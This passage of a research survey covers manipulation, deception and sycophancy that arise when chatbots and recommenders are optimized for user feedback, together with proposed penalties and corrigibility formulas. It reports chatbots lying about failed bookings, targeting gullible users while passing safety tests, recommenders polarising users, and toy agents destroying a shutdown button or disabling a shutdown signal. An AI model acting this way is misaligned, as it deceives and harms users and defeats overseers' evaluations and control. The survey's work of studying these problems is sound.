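*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to manipulate and deceive. Language models played the users and rated each of the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down,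 then trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the top-rated ones and fewer like the bottom-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings levelled off.

They built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them.

| Setting | The simulated user | What raises the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Badly wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | Encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
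| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot sees the error | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking worked, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Trying it, because the user then has a good time | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
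| Politics | Asks a question that gives away their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot almost never behaved badly, except sometimes in the advice setting. New behaviour could arise only through random variation in its answers, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

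At first every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning that the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would thank a therapist for an unwelcome truth. So Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with users who rewarded good advice. Each user had a short profile describing their job, history and character, much like a chatbot's stored memories. Gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent.

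The chatbot learned to pick out gameable users even when they made up only 2% of all users. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller shares, and it persisted when the user profiles didn't mention gullibility. One would expect this from maximizing the average rating, since a chatbot that treats both groups alike gets lower ratings from one of them. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the individual rater.

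The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a myopic objective would have offered little protection. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase much further.

The experiments are partly artificial, because the booking tool always fails and the harmful choice in the advice setting reliably improves the user's mood. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and they don't estimate how often it would. As evidence from real people, they cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

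### Safeguards that changed the behaviour

One attempted remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour didn't fall by much. But the models scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

Another was to have a stronger language model read the conversations and veto harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, though no version of the veto was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the stronger model had let through. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit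 New York in this weather. Users may find this harder to notice than a false claim about a booking, which they will eventually discover when the ticket is missing.

Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the trained models from the original, and the difference in their scores disappeared when 2% of users were gameable. The test questions presumably didn't contain the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

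Williams and colleagues also let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent. The reasoning looks like evidence of it, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

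*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also used simulated, gameable users, and found that the design of the environment determined whether safety training reduced or increased harmful behaviour. The users' preferences varied between settings. In one, users who wanted encouragement gave lower scores to hedging and deflection and higher scores to answers that asked questions. In another, the score mostly tracked how well an answer matched the user's beliefs.

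### Thumbs up from real users

Developers have also trained chatbots on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a reward model learned to predict which messages would get a "Love Reaction", and the chatbot was trained on those predictions alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. The chatbot began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" The share of answers containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% in the original model to 2.0% with a moderate weight on Love Reactions and 2.8% with a heavy one. With the heavy weight, the model sometimes said goodbye over and over.

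*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, offers a likely explanation. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people thank each other and say good night, so a reward model could learn to reward the pleasantries themselves. Users also tended to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the reward model learned to score long answers above questions. The team judged such signals unsuitable for direct training and kept them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several user behaviours over different time horizons, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalise it.

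The repeated goodbyes are a clear case of a model exploiting a measure. There is no sign that they changed users, and they may not even have pleased them, since the chatbot was maximizing predicted love rather than actual love.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

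OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company's explanation is an early assessment and describes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, which included updates to memory and fresher data.

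Before the release, OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it relied on the favourable results. Users' approval had helped to train the model and then helped to decide whether the training had worked, so the evaluation was unlikely to catch a fault that came from training on approval. The episode is good evidence that approval can favour sycophancy in a real product, but it doesn't show how a few days of flattery affected users.

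### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested that directly. The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, using 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of behaviour. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers took 2,000 of the cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models still sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

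The human figure for those posts is 0% only because of how the researchers chose the posts. Reddit users may also be harsher than the people one would normally ask. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter from Shaoshuai Meng, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

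The experiments with people don't depend on that baseline. The 2,405 participants, all in the United States, were assigned an answer that either affirmed the user's actions or disapproved of them. In each of the first two experiments described here, about 800 people imagined being in a dispute from the forum and read one reply. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot in that experiment endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

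| Effect of the affirming answer, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

On the seven-point scale, the live chat raised people's belief that they were right by about one point and lowered their willingness to repair things by about half a point. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving answer, compared with 50% after an affirming one. The two outcomes in the table did not differ significantly according to whether the tone was warm or neutral, or whether people were told that the reply came from a human or an AI.

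This is strong evidence that a chatbot's answers can change what people think of their own conduct. But there was no neutral group for comparison, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. The affirming answers may have made people more stubborn, the disapproving ones may have made them more contrite, or, probably, both. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so the evidence that people's judgment changed is stronger than the evidence that it got worse.

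Participants also preferred the affirming answers. They rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and, in the experiments where the source was openly an AI, were about 13% more likely to say they would come back. Cheng and colleagues treat this intention to return as a sign of dependence, though stating it after one session is not the same as being dependent. They argue that developers have little reason to remove a feature that keeps customers. The researchers chose how each chatbot would behave, so their experiments don't show that training on approval produces such behaviour. That evidence has to come from the training experiments and from GPT-4o.

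### High ratings for harmful conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has data on how people rate conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions. For example, someone who loves a local forest might ask an AI to write a letter to the council, then send it even though it doesn't express their view.

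A person's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. On a test set, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

Anthropic estimates that severe potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the target of a conspiracy, or wrote messages that users sent to their partners unchanged.

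The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgments in none. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot. But the researchers can't tell from a transcript whether the person would have believed the same thing without Claude.

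Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, partly because regret was one of those signs. But when users had apparently come to hold false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. A person who has been convinced of a conspiracy has no reason to mark the conversation down, so their rating doesn't reveal the problem.

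Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. The data therefore support the modest claim that users often approve of conversations that could harm them, and sometimes of ones that apparently did. To address this kind of problem, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose an optional mode that optimises for long-term wellbeing instead of approval.

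These users typically chose to ask Claude what to do, whether they were right, or what to write, and accepted the answer. Anthropic describes people voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude going along with it. Some may have wanted to defer, and the study's definition allows for deference that fits a person's values.

High user ratings for disempowering answers also don't automatically become a training incentive to produce them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The reward model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It apparently favoured disempowering answers less than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would, but it didn't reliably penalise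 them.

### Agreeable models without a motive to influence

Much of this has a simpler explanation. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, much of which is agreeable, and then learns from raters who like agreement. An earlier study led by Sharma found that raters in a set of Anthropic's preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs (summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). A chatbot could learn to agree with users from such ratings without being rewarded for changing the users.

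Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, made this explanation precise. Let π_base(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x before training, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. Training that maximizes the score while staying close to the original model leads ideally to

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

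where β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user states something false and the original model agrees 20% of the time. The reward model gives agreement a score of 1 and correction a score of 0. At β = 1, the trained model agrees 40% of the time, and at β = 2 it agrees 65% of the time. When β is small, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. A model that already corrects the error almost every time has little agreement to amplify.

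This formula does not include the user's later state of mind. A fixed reward model scores the answer directly, so there is no path through the user's mind, which an instrumental control incentive requires. Sycophancy can therefore grow without any incentive to change the user, and is weak evidence of such an incentive. The path could reappear if a company kept collecting ratings from people the chatbot had already influenced.

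The simpler explanation accounts well enough for GPT-4o and for the therapy and politics settings, where the simulated users already wanted encouragement or agreement. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", a word they think suits deeper and more lasting changes to a person.

It doesn't fit the advice setting as well. There the later rating depends on whether the user goes ahead with the harmful act, so the chatbot gains by changing the user's decision. In the booking setting, it gains by making the user lose interest in the trip. These are the best examples of an influence incentive in a trained language model, but they rest on simulated users, and the researchers designed the advice setting so that the user's decision would affect the rating. When ratings depend on users' decisions, training will lead the chatbot to influence those decisions.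 How often real feedback has this kind of dependence is an open question. One possible case is a company that rewards its chatbot for return visits, since the participants who talked to a flattering chatbot trusted it more and meant to return to it.

The remedy depends on the explanation. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. That may be enough if raters' tastes are the whole problem. But a chatbot that talks a traveller out of a flight isn't agreeing with them, so a penalty on agreement wouldn't prevent this.

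## A recommender penalised for shifting its users' tastes

A penalty can also apply to the change in the user, however the system causes it, whether by flattery, omission or a carefully chosen playlist. In this approach, called influence-limited optimisation, the system maximises its reward but loses points or breaks a limit when a person's mental state moves too far from a baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a version for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* and tested it on simulated users.

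Like Farquhar and colleagues, they worry that a recommender can gain by shifting its users' tastes toward ones that are easier to serve. A platform may have more videos for football fans than for opera lovers, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. If the system replaced someone's preferences but that person kept clicking, the usual engagement figures wouldn't show a problem.

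### Forecasting the shift before release

The first step is to predict where a new recommender would take its users. A platform can't see anyone's tastes. It sees only which items it offered (the *slate*) and which one the user picked. To get from picks to tastes, the method assumes a *choice model*, a known rule for how people choose given what they like. Preferences at time t are a vector u_t, an item is a vector x, and the item's value to the user is the product of the two, which is large when they point the same way. In the experiments the rule was

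$$\mathbb{P}(x_t=x\mid s_t,u_t)\ \propto\ \mathbb{P}(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta\,x^{\top}u_t}$$

where P(s_t = x) is the item's share of the slate and β is how reliably the user picks what they like best.

A neural network then estimates a person's next preferences from their past slates and picks. The choice model turns this estimate into a prediction of the next pick, and training compares the prediction with the real pick. Nobody has to label people's tastes or specify how they change. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it propose a slate, simulate the user's pick, add both to the history and repeat. The forecast is the average over many such runs.

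Existing users pose an extra problem because an earlier recommender may already have changed their tastes. For these users, a second network uses their later picks to estimate the tastes they had when they joined, and a third predicts how those tastes would have developed under a different recommender. These predictions were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

The choice model is the weakest assumption here, since different preferences can produce the same picks, as in Armstrong's heroin example. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues reply that the problem looks too hard without some such assumption, and that earlier work on preference shifts had assumed full knowledge of how preferences change. A platform can partly check its choice model by how well it predicts people's picks, because a wrong model predicted them less well in the researchers' tests.

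### Safe shifts and the distance from them

A forecast doesn't show whether the change is bad. The researchers list a few *safe shifts*, which they trust not to be especially harmful, instead of defining good changes. They treat large departures from the safe shifts as a warning.

The cruder safe shift is no change from the initial preferences, u_0. The other, the *natural preference shift*, is ideally how someone's tastes would develop if they could see and take in all the available content and had full control over their own development. Since nobody can collect data on such a person, the researchers substitute a user who gets random slates.

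They measure the distance between the actual course of someone's preferences and a safe one by asking how much the person's picks would be worth under each:

$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

Here π is the recommender's policy and x_t^π is the item the user picks under it. Suppose a recommender has turned someone into a fan of war films. They now value each war film at 9 but would otherwise have valued it at 2, so each one adds 7 to the distance.

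The penalised objective is engagement minus two weighted distances, one from the initial preferences and one from the preferences under random slates:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})\big]-\nu_1 D(u^{\pi},u_0)-\nu_2 D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{rnd}})$$

The term r̂_t(u) is the value of the item picked at step t to someone with preferences u, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the penalty weights. Both distances contain the current engagement, so the terms can be regrouped:

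$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})+\nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big]$$

In this form, the objective scores every item by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had if shown random slates. It is roughly a blend of the real-time, initial and natural-shifts objectives from the dynamic-reward model. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe it as a hedge against uncertainty about how bad a shift in preferences is, and point out that current systems in effect assume it isn't bad at all.

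The regrouped formula also shows how large the weights ν₁ and ν₂ can sensibly be. If they add up to 1, the user's current tastes stop counting. If they add up to more than 1, the system gains by offering things the user currently dislikes. The experiments used ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3, which weights the three judges equally.

D isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because it can be negative. If a recommender shows someone cat videos until they are sick of them, they may give a value of 1 to a video they would once have valued at 6. D is then −5, and the penalty becomes a bonus. D also covers only the items that people pick, so a feed full of football could destroy someone's love of opera without increasing the penalty. The researchers say that designers could easily substitute another measure.

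### What the penalty cost in engagement

The researchers used simulated users because checking the method requires knowing people's true preferences. Each user's taste and each item was a direction on a circle, and users valued items more the closer they were to their taste. Most users started near 130°. The researchers made users more predictable around 80° and 270°, with the greatest potential for engagement at 270°. Users tended to adopt tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, and they expected future feeds to look like the current one.

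With random slates, users' tastes drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement moved them the other way and concentrated them in a narrow range. A myopic recommender had the same effect, but weaker. The table gives the total value of users' picks over a run, scored by each of the three judges and averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes under random slates |
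|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its content scored about zero when judged by the users' initial tastes. The penalty raised that score to 6.21 and cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. It may be fairer to compare the penalised recommender with the ordinary myopic one, against which the loss is about 8%. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) report in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are still largely experimental and not yet widespread in production, so many companies would lose less than 30% of their engagement.

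The researchers also add up the three scores, and the penalised long-horizon recommender has the highest total, at 16.05 against 6.33 for the unpenalised one. This is weak evidence that its influence was better, because the sum is exactly what the penalised system was trained to maximise. The result does show that training can reduce the shifts that the formula measures, and in plots, users' tastes stayed closer to both safe courses.

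In these runs, the recommenders trained on the true simulated users. A real platform would have to train on a learned model of its users, and here that worked almost as well, with a total of 15.52 for the penalised long-horizon recommender. But the learned model overestimated the total for the system that most needed monitoring, an unpenalised recommender trained in the same way, giving 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked both penalised long-horizon systems above both unpenalised ones, so its estimates might help a company choose between recommenders, but they would be a poor way to certify that a recommender's influence is below some limit.

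### Where the choice flips

The same figures show how much the penalty weight matters. Suppose a company has all four recommenders and picks the one with the highest penalised score, using a single weight ν for both distances. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender's distances are 7.49 + 0.08 = 7.57 and 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58. They total 16.15, so its score is 7.49 − 16.15ν.

| Recommender | Penalised score | ν = 0 | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.14 | ν = 0.2 |
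|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 − 7.42ν | 5.71 | 4.97 | 4.67 | 4.23 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 − 16.15ν | 7.49 | 5.88 | 5.23 | 4.26 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 − 5.69ν | 6.20 | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.06 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 + 0.22ν | 5.28 | 5.30 | 5.31 | 5.32 |

The choice flips twice. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender wins until 7.49 − 16.15ν = 6.20 − 5.69ν, which is at ν ≈ 0.12. The penalised myopic one then wins until ν ≈ 0.16, and the penalised long-horizon one wins from there on. (Its score rises with ν because its distance from the initial tastes is negative. Users liked its content a little less than they would have with their original tastes.)

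The method doesn't determine the right weight for the penalty, and a weight that works today may not work after an upgrade. A system can still score higher by changing people if the gain outweighs the penalty. For example, if the unpenalised long-horizon recommender scored 10 in engagement instead of 7.49, with the other two judges' scores unchanged, it would still rank first until ν ≈ 0.22.

### Polarising people to get more clicks

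Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, also found an incentive to shift users' tastes, in a simulation quite different from this circle of tastes. They say a recommender exploits *user tampering* if it makes recommendations that it wouldn't have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

The recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point per click. One of the five kinds of user, "strong left", starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each post from the opposing side multiplies the user's chance of clicking posts from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. This rule crudely models evidence that seeing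 a lot of opposing content on social media can polarise people. The recommender has no model of anyone's opinions, and its only inputs are how many posts from each source it has shown and how many were clicked.

An example with the factor fixed at 1.1 shows the incentive. If the strong-left user's views stayed the same, 30 left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing posts first would get less than one click, but it would raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to the ceiling. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

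The trained recommender behaved much this way. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the run finding out what they liked and most of the second quarter showing them right-wing posts, then switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left centrists alone, since its posts couldn't polarise them. It used the same strategy on kinds of user that weren't included in training.

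This result supports the same conclusion with a different user model and a different learning algorithm, but both teams built the effect that their systems exploited into their simulations, and neither simulation shows how often real recommenders exploit it. Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that a much simpler policy earned similar rewards by showing random posts for the first third of the run and then sticking with the most successful source. Tampering was hardly necessary to earn those rewards, but the system learned to do it every time they repeated the training.

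### Is the natural course a good standard?

Using random slates as the baseline also causes a problem in the polarisation example. Thirty random posts would include about ten from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.1, seven are enough to reach the ceiling. The strong-left user's "natural" course therefore ends with the same preferences as the tampering produces, and the penalty for leaving that course would be zero in the last third of the run. The penalty for leaving the initial preferences would still apply, which is a good reason to use both.

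Someone's tastes may change for the worse even without a recommender. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is useful against manipulation but inadequate where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. If a man was watching more and more gambling videos, a recommender that got him interested in woodworking would be penalised for every woodworking video he had come to enjoy. As with Diana and Bob, the formula gives this change and the opposite one the same penalty if the scores are the same.

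Carroll, Dragan and colleagues reply that their list of safe shifts was not meant to be complete. They expect the method to penalise some harmless recommenders, and they treat a large distance from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate. This is a good answer when people use the distance as a test before release, since someone can look at the woodworking videos and approve them. During training, nobody reviews the changes, and the penalty steers the system away from welcome and unwelcome ones alike.

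The natural course is also impossible to observe directly, because nobody can watch the same person both with and without a recommender. Platforms can run randomised experiments, though. In one described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix put users into eight groups of about a million each and, for five weeks, replaced some of their recommendations with titles from a chosen category, such as unscripted shows. The paper used the experiment to check a model of how recommendations affect choices. A model of changing tastes would need similarly varied data, probably over a longer period. In the simulation, half of the training data came from a recommender that showed the baseline's own slates 80% of the time, which is far more help than a real platform's records would give.

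Other systems may have shaped the baseline already. Estimating someone's tastes from the day they joined a platform can remove that platform's influence but not the influence of the apps they used before. Random slates are affected too, because they draw on whatever people upload, and De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators move towards formats they know will get high engagement. The platform's own past interventions can also have lasting effects. In a large randomised experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a temporary campaign for a social good made a platform more engaging even after the campaign ended, because the recommender had learned from how people behaved during it. A measurement of those users' "normal" behaviour a month later would therefore have included the campaign's effects.

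### Budgets, stable feeds and wary users

Newer proposals change the form of the limit or who sets it. Like the penalty, they rest on theory and simulation, so no one yet knows how well any of them would limit changes in real people's tastes.

Kanwal and Tran treat preferences as states that evolve during interaction, and they replace the penalty with a budget. If θ_t is the person's preference state, π₀ is the baseline policy and d is a measure of distance, the gap at time t is

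$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

A policy is admissible only if the gaps add up to no more than the budget B over the whole run and no single gap exceeds δ_max. Extra engagement can't offset a breach of either limit. The baseline can vary with the setting. For a teaching system it might be a human tutor, so a student who changed as much as they would have with the tutor would use none of the budget. This permits some welcome change, but as with Kanwal and Tran's limit on inner conflict, the designers have to supply the details. Another weakness is that the formula compares averages, so a feed that was equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right could register no change.

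Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, offers some help with choosing weights. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model users whose opinions respond to their friends, their own inner beliefs and the recommendations. The baseline is where opinions would settle without a recommender. The objective rewards recommendations that match users' opinions, and it penalises extreme opinions, departures from the baseline, forceful recommendations and large differences between what connected users see. If each term has the same weight for all users and topics, the best policy is sure to keep opinions stable when

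$$w_{\text{departure}}+w_{\text{polarisation}}>\frac{w_{\text{engagement}}^2}{4\,w_{\text{force}}}$$

If the weight on engagement doubles, the combined penalty on departure and polarisation must therefore quadruple. If the weight on engagement is too high, the best policy may let opinions grow without limit, or there may be no best policy.

This gives designers a minimum for the penalties, which the earlier method lacks. But stable opinions aren't necessarily people's own. The two penalties on the left are added together, so a designer could meet the condition with a heavy penalty on polarisation and almost none on departure. Such a recommender might draw everyone towards neutral opinions, including people who would have held firm views without it. Mariano and Frasca also assume that the recommender can observe everyone's opinions and that its designers know how opinions respond. Their follow-up,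 *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), relaxes the first assumption with recommenders that use only part of the network's opinions but perform less well.

Users can also limit the influence themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that content affects them and engage less to keep their opinions from drifting. In the model, these users can prevent or restrict unwanted shifts and still benefit from the platform. Unlike a formula, a person can tell welcome new interests from unwelcome ones, but only if they notice the change before they stop minding it. A left-wing user in the tampering simulation would see a run of annoying right-wing posts followed by a feed they liked, and might well conclude that the recommender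 had improved.

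## Leaving out effects that run through the mind

A system penalized for changing someone will still do it if the gain is large enough. Designers can instead remove the gain by scoring each action as if the person's state of mind had developed without that action. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea with their path-specific objectives. An earlier version concerned a shutdown button.

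### An AI that takes its shutdown button as given

Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah. In the post's example, an AI has four possible actions, and the value of each depends on whether someone presses a shutdown button.

| Action | Does someone press the button? | Value if the button is unpressed | Value if the button is pressed |
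|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary AI would destroy the button, because that actually gets it 9, while the other actions get it 0, 5 and 0. Olah and Taylor's AI takes the button's state as given when it compares actions. If the button is unpressed, making ten paperclips beats destroying the button by 10 to 9. If the button is pressed, shutting down beats pressing it by 10 to 5. Either way, the AI has no reason to interfere with the button.

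It's less clear what the AI should do instead. If it makes ten paperclips, the button gets pressed, and given a pressed button it should have shut down. If it shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and it should have made paperclips. The only solution is to randomise. Let p be the probability of a press. Shutting down is then worth 10p and making paperclips 10(1 − p), so the two are equal at p = 1/2, and the AI does each half the time. In general, a rule d for choosing actions is optimal if no alternative rule d′ scores higher on

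$$v_d(d')=\mathbb{E}\,[U(C)],\quad\text{where } A\sim d,\ \ A'\sim d',\ \ B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\ \ C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B))$$

Here B is the state of the button, C is the outcome, U is its value, and do(A) means that A is set from outside. The button responds to an action A drawn from the AI's real rule, while everything else responds to A′. The AI in the example scores 5 on this measure but actually gets 0 every time, because the button is pressed exactly when the AI makes paperclips.

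Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler formula in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. It fixes the probability that someone presses the button in advance and picks the best action given that probability. One commenter objected that the fixed probability might have little to do with the AI's real behaviour. If it comes from a default under which nobody would press the button, the AI will be sure that nobody will, and won't spend effort checking.

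Another commenter found a loophole. The AI could enter a lottery and press the button unless it wins. The button then stays unpressed only when the AI has won, so a formula that scores outcomes *given* an unpressed button rates this plan highly. Scoring what would happen if someone *set* the button to unpressed closes the loophole, since setting the button wouldn't change the winning ticket. Path-specific objectives use this second kind of hypothetical.

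A more recent approach gets an AI to accept shutdown without randomising. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lets the agent refuse any change to its goal, including shutdown, without losing reward. Each action then earns the reward it would have brought if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. In a grid world where the agent crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, an ordinary agent refuses the request. If the designers ban refusals, it detours to disable the signal, and if they reward acceptance, it triggers requests on purpose. With Hudson's reward, it heads straight for its target and shuts down if asked.

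### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea from buttons to anything designers would rather an agent didn't steer. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a *delicate* part, Z. A state is delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example.

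A state might be subtle for several reasons. There may be no agreed ranking of its possible values, or it may be wrong to write one down. Designers may have a ranking in mind but be bad at describing it. The law may forbid the reward, as when a trading system would profit by moving a market price. The state may be the program that computes the reward, so an agent that changes it can escape the punishment for doing so. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, much as we ask judges to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

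Taking away the reward for influence makes a system safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to sway them in many directions. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, although a single counterexample can disprove it.

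### Holding the mind to its default course

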